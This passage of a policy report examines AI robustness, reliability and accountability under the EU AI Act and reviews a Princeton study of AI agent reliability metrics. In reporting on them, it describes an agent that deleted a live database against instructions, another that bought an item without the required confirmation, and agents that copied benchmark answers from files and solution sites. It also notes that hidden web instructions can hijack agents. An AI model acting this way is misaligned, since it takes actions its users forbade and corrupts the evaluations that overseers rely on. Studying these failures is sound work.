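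None of the texts gives the woman much help if she is harmed. A complete log is enough to satisfy the security definition of accountability. NIST adds that transparency is often necessary for redress. The OECD offers her the most help, since it holds developers and operators accountable for the system's proper functioning and wants people harmed by an output to be able to challenge it. But it doesn't name a forum that could hear her complaint and impose consequences.

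These duties are also voluntary. NIST offers its framework for voluntary use, companies can ignore an ISO standard unless a law or contract refers to it, and the OECD's principles are recommendations. The EU, by contrast, has made robustness a legal duty for some AI systems.

### The words that governments and researchers use

These arrangements matter more because governments and researchers focus on different qualities and use different vocabularies. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States with research papers on AI.

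They read and annotated the policy documents by hand. For the research papers, they used software to identify about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021, then kept the 322,209 whose titles or abstracts contained at least one term from a list based mostly on NIST's. They also reviewed 650 papers by hand, the 50 most cited in 2021 for each of 13 terms.

Six terms appeared consistently in the policy documents: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. In research, reliability was the most common term and accountability the least common. In 2021, 14,812 papers mentioned reliability in their title or abstract, and only 276 mentioned accountability.

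That ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference. About a third of the reliability papers that Toney-Wails and colleagues reviewed were about using AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine. They probably also missed some work on accountability. To find AI papers, they used software trained on papers from an online archive, counting as AI only those labeled with certain subjects, such as machine learning, computer vision and robotics. The archive's label for computing and society was not included, so the software may have learned to exclude the kind of paper most likely to discuss accountability.

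The list of six terms does not mean that governments ignore reliability. The annotation scheme had no theme for reliability or robustness, although the scheme came from reading the documents. The paper's summary of Australia's principles describes their purpose as ensuring that AI is "safe, secure, and reliable".

Most of the robustness papers used the word roughly as NIST does, but they usually claimed that one method was more robust than another. Such a comparison doesn't help a regulator who needs a minimum level of robustness. Most of the accountability papers discussed the concept or its importance, and few proposed a way to improve accountability in a particular case.

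All five countries stressed accountability in their policy documents, but only two specified who is responsible when a government agency uses AI. In Canada, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone that official names, is responsible. In the United Kingdom, data protection officers are directly responsible for governing the risks to data. Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom wanted the person affected to take part in the process, and Australia also mentioned possible compensation.

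Toney-Wails and colleagues concluded that the differences in definition were modest and that the two communities could overcome them. That seems right for reliability and robustness, since many researchers already use the words much as NIST does. Accountability is harder, because research on how to achieve it is lacking and a shared definition would not fix that. Their counts stop in 2021, before ChatGPT brought AI to hundreds of millions of people, so the balance may have changed since.

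## The EU AI Act and the legal duty of robustness

The EU also began with voluntary principles. In April 2019, a group of experts working for the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under these guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. "Robust" had a broad meaning that covered a system's effects on society as well as its technical quality.

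The guidelines also set out seven more specific requirements. One was "technical robustness and safety", which included accuracy, resistance to attack, fallback plans, reliability and reproducibility. Reliability was therefore part of robustness, as it was in the OECD's principles, published a month later. The experts called a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. By the working definitions, this is closer to robustness, since that definition doesn't include a length of time or an acceptable rate of failure.

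Accountability was a separate requirement with four parts. Auditors had to be able to examine a system, organisations had to reduce and report its harmful effects, developers had to document any trade-offs between requirements, and people who were harmed had to have a way to get redress.

*Lost in Vagueness* describes the AI Act of 2024 as building on the expert group's work. The Act turned many of these ideas into law for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, policing or deciding who is entitled to public benefits. Others are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The software that sorted housing benefit claims would be in the first group, and mammography software would normally be in the second. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and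 sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as the welfare office, is the deployer.

Recital 27 of the Act lists all seven of the 2019 requirements and explains six of them. The one it leaves unexplained is accountability. (Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves.)

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The duty of robustness is in Article 15, which has five paragraphs. Some papers number them differently, so the numbering here follows the official text, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

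Under paragraph 1, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include robustness. The word "reliability" doesn't appear in the article, although consistent performance over a system's life is close to it.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that they tested as well. A deployer should therefore receive some figures, but the provider decides how high those figures need to be.

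Paragraph 4 contains most of what the article requires on robustness. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisor, gives the example of software that ranks employees for promotion. The software collects records from several sources, and a fault in any of them could leave an employee with missing information and an unfairly low score. It therefore lists employees whose records contain less information than average, so that staff can fill the gaps, and can also produce a second ranking using estimates of the missing information.

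Providers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75 Resilience of high-risk AI systems*, on ai-act-law.eu, explains this option and suggests mechanisms for safely interrupting a system when something abnormal happens. AESIA recommends that a system alert the people responsible and then shut itself down if nobody responds within a safe time.

A system that has shut down is safe, but it isn't robust by the working definition, because it has stopped performing. This difference matters to an office comparing claims sorters. One sorter might read crooked scans correctly, while another sends them all to a caseworker. Both vendors could call their software robust under the Act, but the second sorter would leave the office with far more work.

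Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its future inputs. Suppose the police use software to flag false crime reports, and the software keeps learning from closed cases. If officers stop investigating the reports it flags, they will never find evidence that some of those reports were true. The reports then enter the training data as false, and the software learns to repeat its mistakes. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible in systems that "continue to learn" after reaching the market. Software that a vendor retrains once a year on the same records could have the same problem, but it isn't obvious whether the duty covers it. AESIA counts planned updates as well as automatic learning.

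Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include data poisoning and adversarial examples, so the Act treats adversarial robustness as cybersecurity, as NIST mostly does. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by Nolte, Rateike and Finck, interprets the robustness requirement as covering unintended causes and the cybersecurity requirement as covering deliberate ones.

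The distinction between robustness and cybersecurity has practical effects. An amendment in 2026 confirmed that a system that meets the conditions of a separate EU law on the cybersecurity of digital products also meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement. No equivalent rule exists for robustness. For the most powerful general-purpose models, Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity but does not mention robustness.

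Nolte and colleagues also point out that "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible" are different standards. Suppose the vendor of the claims software could raise its score on scans from 90 to 92 in 100 by paying people to label another million forms. The vendor could reasonably decline under the "appropriate" standard, but "as resilient as possible", read literally, might require it to pay for the labelling. Article 8 softens this by requiring providers to take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, but it doesn't settle whether the vendor must pay.

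None of the five paragraphs of Article 15 sets a threshold, so it is unclear from the article alone whether sorting 70 of 100 scans correctly is lawful. The article applies to exam marking, border control and surgical equipment, and a single figure would be too strict for some of these uses and dangerously lax for others. For most of the listed uses, including benefit claims, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. Until someone else sets a threshold, the provider can choose its own pass mark and then certify that it has passed. A regulator may later disagree, and the maximum fine for most large companies is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

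### Accountability as a set of separate duties

The Act spreads the four parts of the 2019 accountability requirement over many articles instead of imposing a general duty to be accountable. The table matches these parts to duties in the adopted text, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

| Part of accountability in 2019 | Nearest duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|
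| Auditability | Keep technical documentation and automatic logs (Articles 11, 12 and 19) |
| Reporting of harms | Monitor the system in use and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) |
| Documented trade-offs | Record trade-offs made to meet the requirements (Annex IV) |
| Redress | Explain certain decisions to the people affected, who may also complain to a regulator (Articles 85 and 86) |

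High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A tenant who learns of an error after seven months may therefore find that the log needed to trace it has been deleted.

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and maintaining their products. It must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This helps with the problem of many hands, because someone at the vendor has to be responsible for testing scans. But the framework makes employees accountable to their own company, so it doesn't give the tenant what they need, which is someone accountable to an outsider.

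Deployers have duties of their own under Article 26. The welfare office must follow the vendor's instructions, give competent staff the authority to oversee the software, and watch how it performs. If the office has reason to think the software poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the software and tell the vendor and the regulator. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their claims.

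After a refusal, the tenant can require the office to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. She can also complain to the national regulator, which can order the vendor to correct or withdraw the software. The regulator can't award her the benefit, so she still has to go to the tribunal for that.

Providers must collect data on how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone may have died as a result. Once these duties apply, a company that kept quiet about an injury, as AECL did in 1986, would be breaking the law. The rule is less useful to tenants than to patients, because a single wrong refusal of housing benefit would probably not count as a serious incident.

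*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adjusted several of these duties in July 2026. The Commission will now publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by September 2027, instead of issuing a binding one. More small companies can use a simplified quality management system. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will usually report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national regulator.

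### Compensation for defective software

A fine under the AI Act goes to the authorities, so people who suffer harm need liability law to get compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for the harm its defective product causes, even if nobody was negligent.

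AESIA mentions an AI-controlled insulin pump as a device that must keep doses within safe limits. If such a pump gave a patient an overdose, she would have to prove that the pump was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court judging this can consider foreseeable uses of the pump and the effects of any ability to keep learning after sale.

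It is hard for an outsider to prove a defect in a learned system, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the patient has a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption. Such a rule would have made it harder for AECL to keep its source code from the Therac-25's victims.

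The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Article 15 could therefore matter in a compensation claim once it applies. But the patient would first have to show that the pump's robustness was not "appropriate", which is difficult without an agreed threshold.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial losses, so the tenant could not use it to recover her missing housing benefit. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Her remedies therefore depend mostly on national law.

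### The missing robustness standard

Lawmakers expected harmonised standards to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. These standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who follows one has met the legal requirements it covers. This presumption applies only once a standards body has published the standard and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

According to *Lost in Vagueness*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC agreed in May 2023 to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in October 2025 they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. They also decided that a draft that did well in its public consultation could skip the final vote. Any comments would then be addressed only in the next version, so a first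 edition might contain faults that reviewers had already found.

The plan for robustness also changed. In December 2025, AESIA still expected accuracy and robustness to form Part 2 of prEN 18229, a draft standard called the AI trustworthiness framework. By July 2026, Part 2 covered transparency, and the other two listed parts covered logging and human oversight, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, dates the start of work on a separate Part 4, for accuracy, to 4 August. DIN gives the same starting date for Part 5, on robustness.

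DIN still lists Part 2 under the title from the old plan, "Accuracy and robustness", but the summary below it describes transparency. A company that orders the draft for advice on testing robustness will probably get advice on a different topic.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, has already been published, so providers can learn how to organise and document their testing before they know which tests the robustness standard will specify. Good procedures are useful, but a company could follow them carefully and still use a test that is much too easy.

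Regulation 2026/1744 gives the late standards, along with delays in setting up national authorities, as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

| Systems | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as sorting benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
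| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The postponement covers Article 15, logging, quality management and the duties of deployers. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents are in another chapter, which the EU didn't postpone. However, they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so these duties presumably have little effect until those rules start to apply.

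Other systems that are on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore keep selling an old hiring program with poor robustness to private employers for years, but would have to comply with all the rules if it redesigned the program to fix the weakness. The exemption spares companies from reworking products they built before the law applied, but it also gives them a reason not to fix old faults.

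Article 15 may also apply more narrowly to medical devices and some other products. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. The EU is moving the requirements for machinery into the separate law on machines.

Work on the robustness standard began 16 months before the first of the new dates, which may be enough time. The quality management standard took at most nine months from the start of public consultation to publication, but it already had a complete draft when the consultation began. If the robustness standard is late again, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" in its place. Otherwise, providers will have to justify their own methods.

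### A detector of false police reports

AESIA wrote its guide to help companies in the meantime. One of its worked examples is software that detects false police reports. The designers worry that certain words could tip a report into the wrong category, and that officers might then ignore a real crime. The guide proposes this test:

1. Select equal numbers of true and false reports.
2. Take a large, general collection of Spanish words.
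3. Make new versions of each report by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Compare the software's answers on the new versions with its answers on the originals.

The example has no pass mark. AESIA leaves it to the provider to set robustness targets that suit the system's purpose and risks.

Suppose a provider tests its software on 100 true reports and 100 false ones, each 200 words long, and the software classifies all of them correctly. The provider then makes ten versions of each report, with ten words changed in every version. The software's answer changes in 40 of the 2,000 versions, or 2%. If 36 of those 40 are true reports that the software now calls false, the rate of this more serious error is 36 in the 1,000 versions of true reports, or 3.6%. The provider should set a separate limit for each kind of error, because the overall rate can understate the more serious one.

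A pass would show that the software's answers seldom depend on a few incidental words, at least for reports like those in the test. The sample size would be only 200, the number of original reports, because ten versions of one report are not independent of each other. If no answer changed, the provider could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of similar reports would fail the same test.

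The test is bad at finding the fault that worried the designers. Suppose the software checks only for the word "insurance" and labels every report containing it false. In the test data, each false report happens to contain the word once and no true report contains it. Changing ten words out of 200 removes "insurance" from only 5% of the versions of the false reports. If the replacements come from a list of 10,000 words, they add "insurance" to about 0.1% of the versions of the true ones. Overall, about 97.4% of the answers stay the same, so the software would pass even though it checks for only one word.

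A better test for this fault would be to deliberately remove or insert suspicious words and check which ones change the answer. The guide includes a property called "relevance", which measures how strongly each input affects the output, but the example doesn't test for it.

Random changes also produce sentences such as "the man stole my Tuesday", which are unlike the differences between real reports. Those differences arise because another officer wrote the report, a victim spoke through an interpreter, or a new kind of fraud appeared. Passing the test would not show that the software is accurate either, since a program that labelled every report true would also pass.

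AESIA acknowledges part of the problem by distinguishing local from global robustness. A local test covers only inputs close to the examples used, while a global guarantee covers every valid input. The guide considers both necessary for high-risk systems. For text, however, a global guarantee is very hard to give. With a list of 10,000 words, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ ways to change exactly ten words in one 200-word report, so no provider could test them all. A mathematical proof would also have to cover reports that nobody can list in advance.

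A second check in the guide compares the software with a simple formula based on how often certain words occur in true and false reports. The formula gives the right answer for every report in a small control group. Outside that group its answers are also guesses, so when the two disagree, the check can't show which one is wrong.

The guide treats robustness as part of reliability, citing the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059. But it defines reliability statistically, as agreement between earlier and later estimates, so a detector that repeats the same mistake every time counts as reliable.

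### General and specific standards

*Lost in Vagueness*, by Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, mainly criticises the use of "robust" without specifying what is robust and to what, which leaves the word with no usable meaning. The police example supports this criticism. AESIA's test specifies both by requiring the software's answer to stay the same after random changes to 5% of the words. The test's weaknesses are easy to see because it is so specific, whereas a bare claim that the detector was "robust" would be too vague to criticise in the same way.

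Tamponi and colleagues think the choice of changes used to test robustness should depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two neural networks that look for disease in medical images. Researchers tested the first, which detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, with six kinds of adversarial attack. The second, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, was trained on images from a hospital in China and tested on American ones. Both tests measured how much worse the network became at separating diseased from healthy images, although an adversarial attack is a very different change from a new source of images.

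The comparison is less convincing as evidence that the two classifiers need different tests. The kidney classifier's training images came from an American cancer archive and its test images came from Aachen in Germany, so it could also be vulnerable to distribution shift. A hospital would want to know about both problems before buying either product. The example shows that researchers chose different tests, and a general standard could have required them to consider both.

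They propose addressing this with layered standards. General standards would set the principles and vocabulary. Standards for particular fields, such as medical imaging, would list the likely changes, their causes and ways to deal with them. The standards bodies would also maintain a public collection of recommended tests and benchmarks, and companies could propose additions and share what they had learned. The collection would help make up for the slow pace of formal standards, since a better attack on image classifiers can appear years before a committee revises its text.

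In a report on the AI Act that Tamponi and colleagues discuss, the Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends general standards, with a small number of requirements for all AI systems and extra rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. A few general standards are easier to write and keep up to date, and they also cover products that don't belong to any one sector, such as a chatbot that answers questions about both medicines and welfare benefits. The centre still expects these standards to be clear and prescriptive enough to guide the choice of tests, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

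The delays since 2023 strengthen the practical case for starting with a general standard. The standards bodies have not yet produced one for robustness, and writing separate ones for hiring, policing and medicine would take many more experts. But the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies supports Tamponi and colleagues. In it, the Commission asks for specifications for particular uses where relevant and, where standards can't cover every use, at least a range of technical options with guidance on applying them.

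A general standard could address much of their criticism by requiring every provider to state all four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's definition, including how large a drop in performance it accepts. That would make weak tests visible to regulators and buyers, as AESIA's example does, but it would not stop a provider from accepting too large a drop. For benefit claims or police reports, someone who understands the consequences of a wrong answer still has to set the limit. The proposed collection of good practice would not be enough to set it, because it would only be advice.

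## The Princeton study that measures the reliability of AI agents

A detector of false police reports gives one answer for each report, so a tester only has to check whether that answer is right. An AI agent is harder to test because it takes actions through software tools over several steps. An agent that handles refunds for an airline might look up a booking, check the fare rules and issue the refund. It could handle a request correctly on Monday and fail on the same request on Tuesday, or send the right refund after showing the customer another customer's booking.

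In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and three colleagues at Princeton University try to measure such differences. They begin with failures by three agents whose makers had judged them capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, which acts for its user on the web, bought something without the required confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law. An average success rate would not distinguish failures like these from a badly formatted answer.

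### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The researchers looked at what engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control mean by reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still works well when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and safety is how little harm its failures cause. The researchers separately measure accuracy, which is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly.

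Each dimension has two to four metrics, scored from 0 to 1. The last column shows the lowest and highest scores on the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, in late November 2026.

| Dimension | Metric | What a score of 1 means | Range for 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeats of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | Repeats use the same actions in the same proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
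| | Order of actions | Repeats use the same actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Repeats take the same time, money and so on | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Tool failures don't lower accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | New data formats and field names don't lower accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompts | Rewording doesn't lower accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
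| | Discrimination | Every success gets more confidence than any failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | The agent is certain and right about every result | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | No task involves a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm severity | Violations do no harm | 0.39–0.88 |

To measure outcome consistency, the testers run each task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, p. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail and 0 if exactly half succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

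The two metrics for actions can differ widely. Suppose an agent looks up the booking, checks the rules, sends the refund and emails the customer. On the next run, it checks the rules before looking up the booking. The mix of actions is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other means substituting two of the four steps, so the score for order is 0.5.

Each robustness metric is a ratio,

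accuracy after the change ÷ ordinary accuracy,

with a maximum of 1. If rewording lowers an agent's accuracy from 80% to 72%, its prompt robustness is 0.9. This is the same measure as the share of clean accuracy that the toll company's classifiers kept in fog.

Calibration and discrimination are both about the agent's confidence in its own work. An agent that is 70% confident about every task, and succeeds on 70% of them, is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is no help to a user who wants to know which results to check. Discrimination is the chance that a random success has a higher confidence than a random failure, the same measure (AUC) that researchers used for the sepsis alerts. The Brier score combines both qualities:

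1 − average of (confidence − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always says 70% gets 0.79. If it said 95% for its successes and 30% for its failures, it would get 0.97.

The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally, and the predictability score uses only the Brier score.

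To score safety, the researchers multiply the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule by the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, then subtract the product from 1. Severity counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They want users to treat safety as a hard limit. Including it would also have raised the overall scores of all 15 agents on the dashboard, since each scores higher on safety than overall.

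But the safety formula also hides rare disasters. An agent that deletes a database in one task out of 100 scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent that makes minor slips in four tasks out of 100 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25). Anyone setting a hard limit would need to look at the worst violations as well as the score.

### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Suppose two agents handle refund requests, and each succeeds 90% of the time. Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Agent B always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the other 10%, perhaps because it can't process tickets bought with loyalty points.

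| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that at least one of eight repeats succeeds | Almost 100% | 90% |
| Chance that all eight repeats succeed | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |

A is better for a programmer who can try something eight times and keep the attempt that works. B is better for the airline, which can send every loyalty ticket to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. With A, the staff would not know which refunds to check.

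The first version of the study calculated this metric incorrectly. If an agent succeeded in four runs out of five, the researchers estimated the variance of its results as 0.20, using a formula meant for inferring the variance of a wider population from a small sample. They divided this by 0.16, the largest variance they took to be possible at that success rate, and subtracted the answer from 1. The result was −0.25, which they raised to 0. Every task with mixed results scored 0 for the same reason, whether the agent succeeded in four runs out of five or only two.

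The corrected formula divides the variance of the five runs themselves, 0.16, by 0.25, the largest variance any pass-or-fail task can have, and subtracts the result from 1. The score is now 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, or (2 × 0.8 − 1)². According to Princeton's dashboard, four readers had independently spotted the mistake.

The correction makes old and new figures hard to compare. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the first version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The current range starts at 0.55, but much of that difference may come from the corrected formula.

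The new score also depends on the number of runs. With only five, an agent looks more consistent on average than it is. Five tosses of a fair coin, for example, can never split evenly, so they always score above 0. Agent A would score about 0.71 on average over five runs instead of 0.64. The researchers chose this because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed, but it means that a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from fifty.

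### Fifteen models and two sets of tasks

The study uses two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and an agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the right final state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26. Each of these tasks therefore accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy.

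The team tested 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

| Company | Models tested |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 with and without extra reasoning, GPT-5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 |

According to the dashboard, the team has not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The study also does not cover the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so its results describe agents from the first half of 2026 and earlier.

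Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off deliberate randomness in its answers, so any differences came from sources such as rounding and the load on the company's servers. The team then made three kinds of change:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.
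- A program injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into the agent's tool calls with a probability of 20%.
- Another program changed the format of the data, for example by writing "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00" or renaming a field.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers accept that there are better ways to measure confidence, but most need access to a model's internals or extra training data, which ordinary customers don't have. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the records of each run for broken rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account.

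Some of these tests are milder or less exact than they sound. In the study's published pseudocode, the fault program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Although 20% of calls are given a fault, the fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). This may be one reason so many agents scored close to 1 for robustness to faults.

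Rewording can also change how hard a question is. One sample question in the study asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. One of its sample rewordings names Paris, which saves the agent a step.

The final version also closed three ways for agents to find GAIA's answers. Agents could open a folder that held a file with the answer, the paths of other files contained the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that publish the solutions. An agent that copies an answer looks accurate and would probably look consistent too.

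### What the tests found

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The newest models were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench. It hardly improved at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can fail in many more ways.

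Outcome consistency was low for most agents. They tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable, though their accuracy improved more than their reliability.

Rewording affected some agents a good deal, while faults and new data formats had little effect on most of them. The researchers call this counterintuitive, but the result may depend on which changes they chose. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, found the opposite pattern, in which agents that withstood rewording were brittle when the task's surroundings changed. Some of their changes were more drastic than a new date format. In one, the agent had to fetch a software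 bug's description from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in its instructions. Both results hold only for the changes tested.

Agents have become noticeably better at estimating how often they fail (calibration), especially Claude models, although every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Their ability to tell which tasks they have failed (discrimination) has improved less. On GAIA it stagnated, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

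Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents on the dashboard score below 0.5 for harm severity, so their violations averaged worse than "medium". The study's labels are also lenient, because the scoring counts anything up to 8 out of 10 as medium at most, while the instructions to GPT-4o describe 6 to 8 as high severity and give the exposure of personal data as an example.

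Accuracy and reliability are closely correlated (0.92) across the 15 agents on the dashboard, but ten more percentage points of accuracy correspond to only about 0.03 more reliability. This is partly because robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 and had little room to rise. The gap between accuracy and reliability also looks smaller when each is measured by its distance from a perfect score. Between the lowest-ranked agent and the highest, the failure rate falls from 83% to 25% and the distance from perfect reliability falls from 0.31 to 0.13, so both fall by more than half.

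Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn against reading too much into the slow trend. If it continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They finalized their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the selection.

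### Whether the scores measure reliability

An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, like the toll-road classifier that labeled every vehicle a car. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes only 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. In principle, an agent could solve the same one task in 100 every time, by the same route, and fail the other 99. If it also correctly predicted which tasks it would solve, it would get a perfect overall score.

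The researchers respond that their metrics measure how an agent fails and should be reported alongside accuracy, which measures how often it fails. This works as long as nobody quotes the reliability score alone, but their use of "reliability" departs from the word's usual meaning. If reliability means performing as required, a system that fails 99 tasks in 100 is unreliable, however consistently it fails. The chance that all eight repeats succeed is closer to that meaning, because a high value requires both accuracy and consistency.

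The metrics also depend on accuracy more than the researchers intended. An agent that states its true success rate for every task, but cannot tell its successes from its failures, has a Brier score of 0.79 if it succeeds 70% of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. Agent A's consistency would rise from 0.64 to 0.96 if its chance of success on each request rose from 90% to 99%.

A related objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. The researchers agree that this is true of a perfect agent but point out that current ones are far from perfect. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as A and B do.

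The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks, so its score leaves out adversarial robustness, and a buyer might mistake that score for a complete one. The omission matters particularly for agents, because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to take them over. The researchers list such attacks as future work and expect them to affect all four dimensions. One of τ-bench's rules covers a similar case, in which customers try to talk the agent out of a policy with threats or false claims of authority.

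The researchers used an AI model, GPT-4o, to judge violations because the possible harms, from lost data to unauthorised purchases, are too varied for fixed rules. They acknowledge that its judgments may be unreliable and hope to have people check them. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged, and could miss violations that a stronger model would notice.

The researchers argue that their metrics could have given warning of the failures at Replit, OpenAI and New York. Tests of harm severity might have caught Replit's assistant deleting data, and tests of compliance might have caught Operator skipping the confirmation. This is plausible but untested, since they did not run the metrics on any of the three systems. They suggest that a low consistency score would have shown that the New York chatbot gave different people different answers, but measuring consistency would not have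 detected illegal advice that it gave to everyone.

### Robustness and safety as parts of reliability

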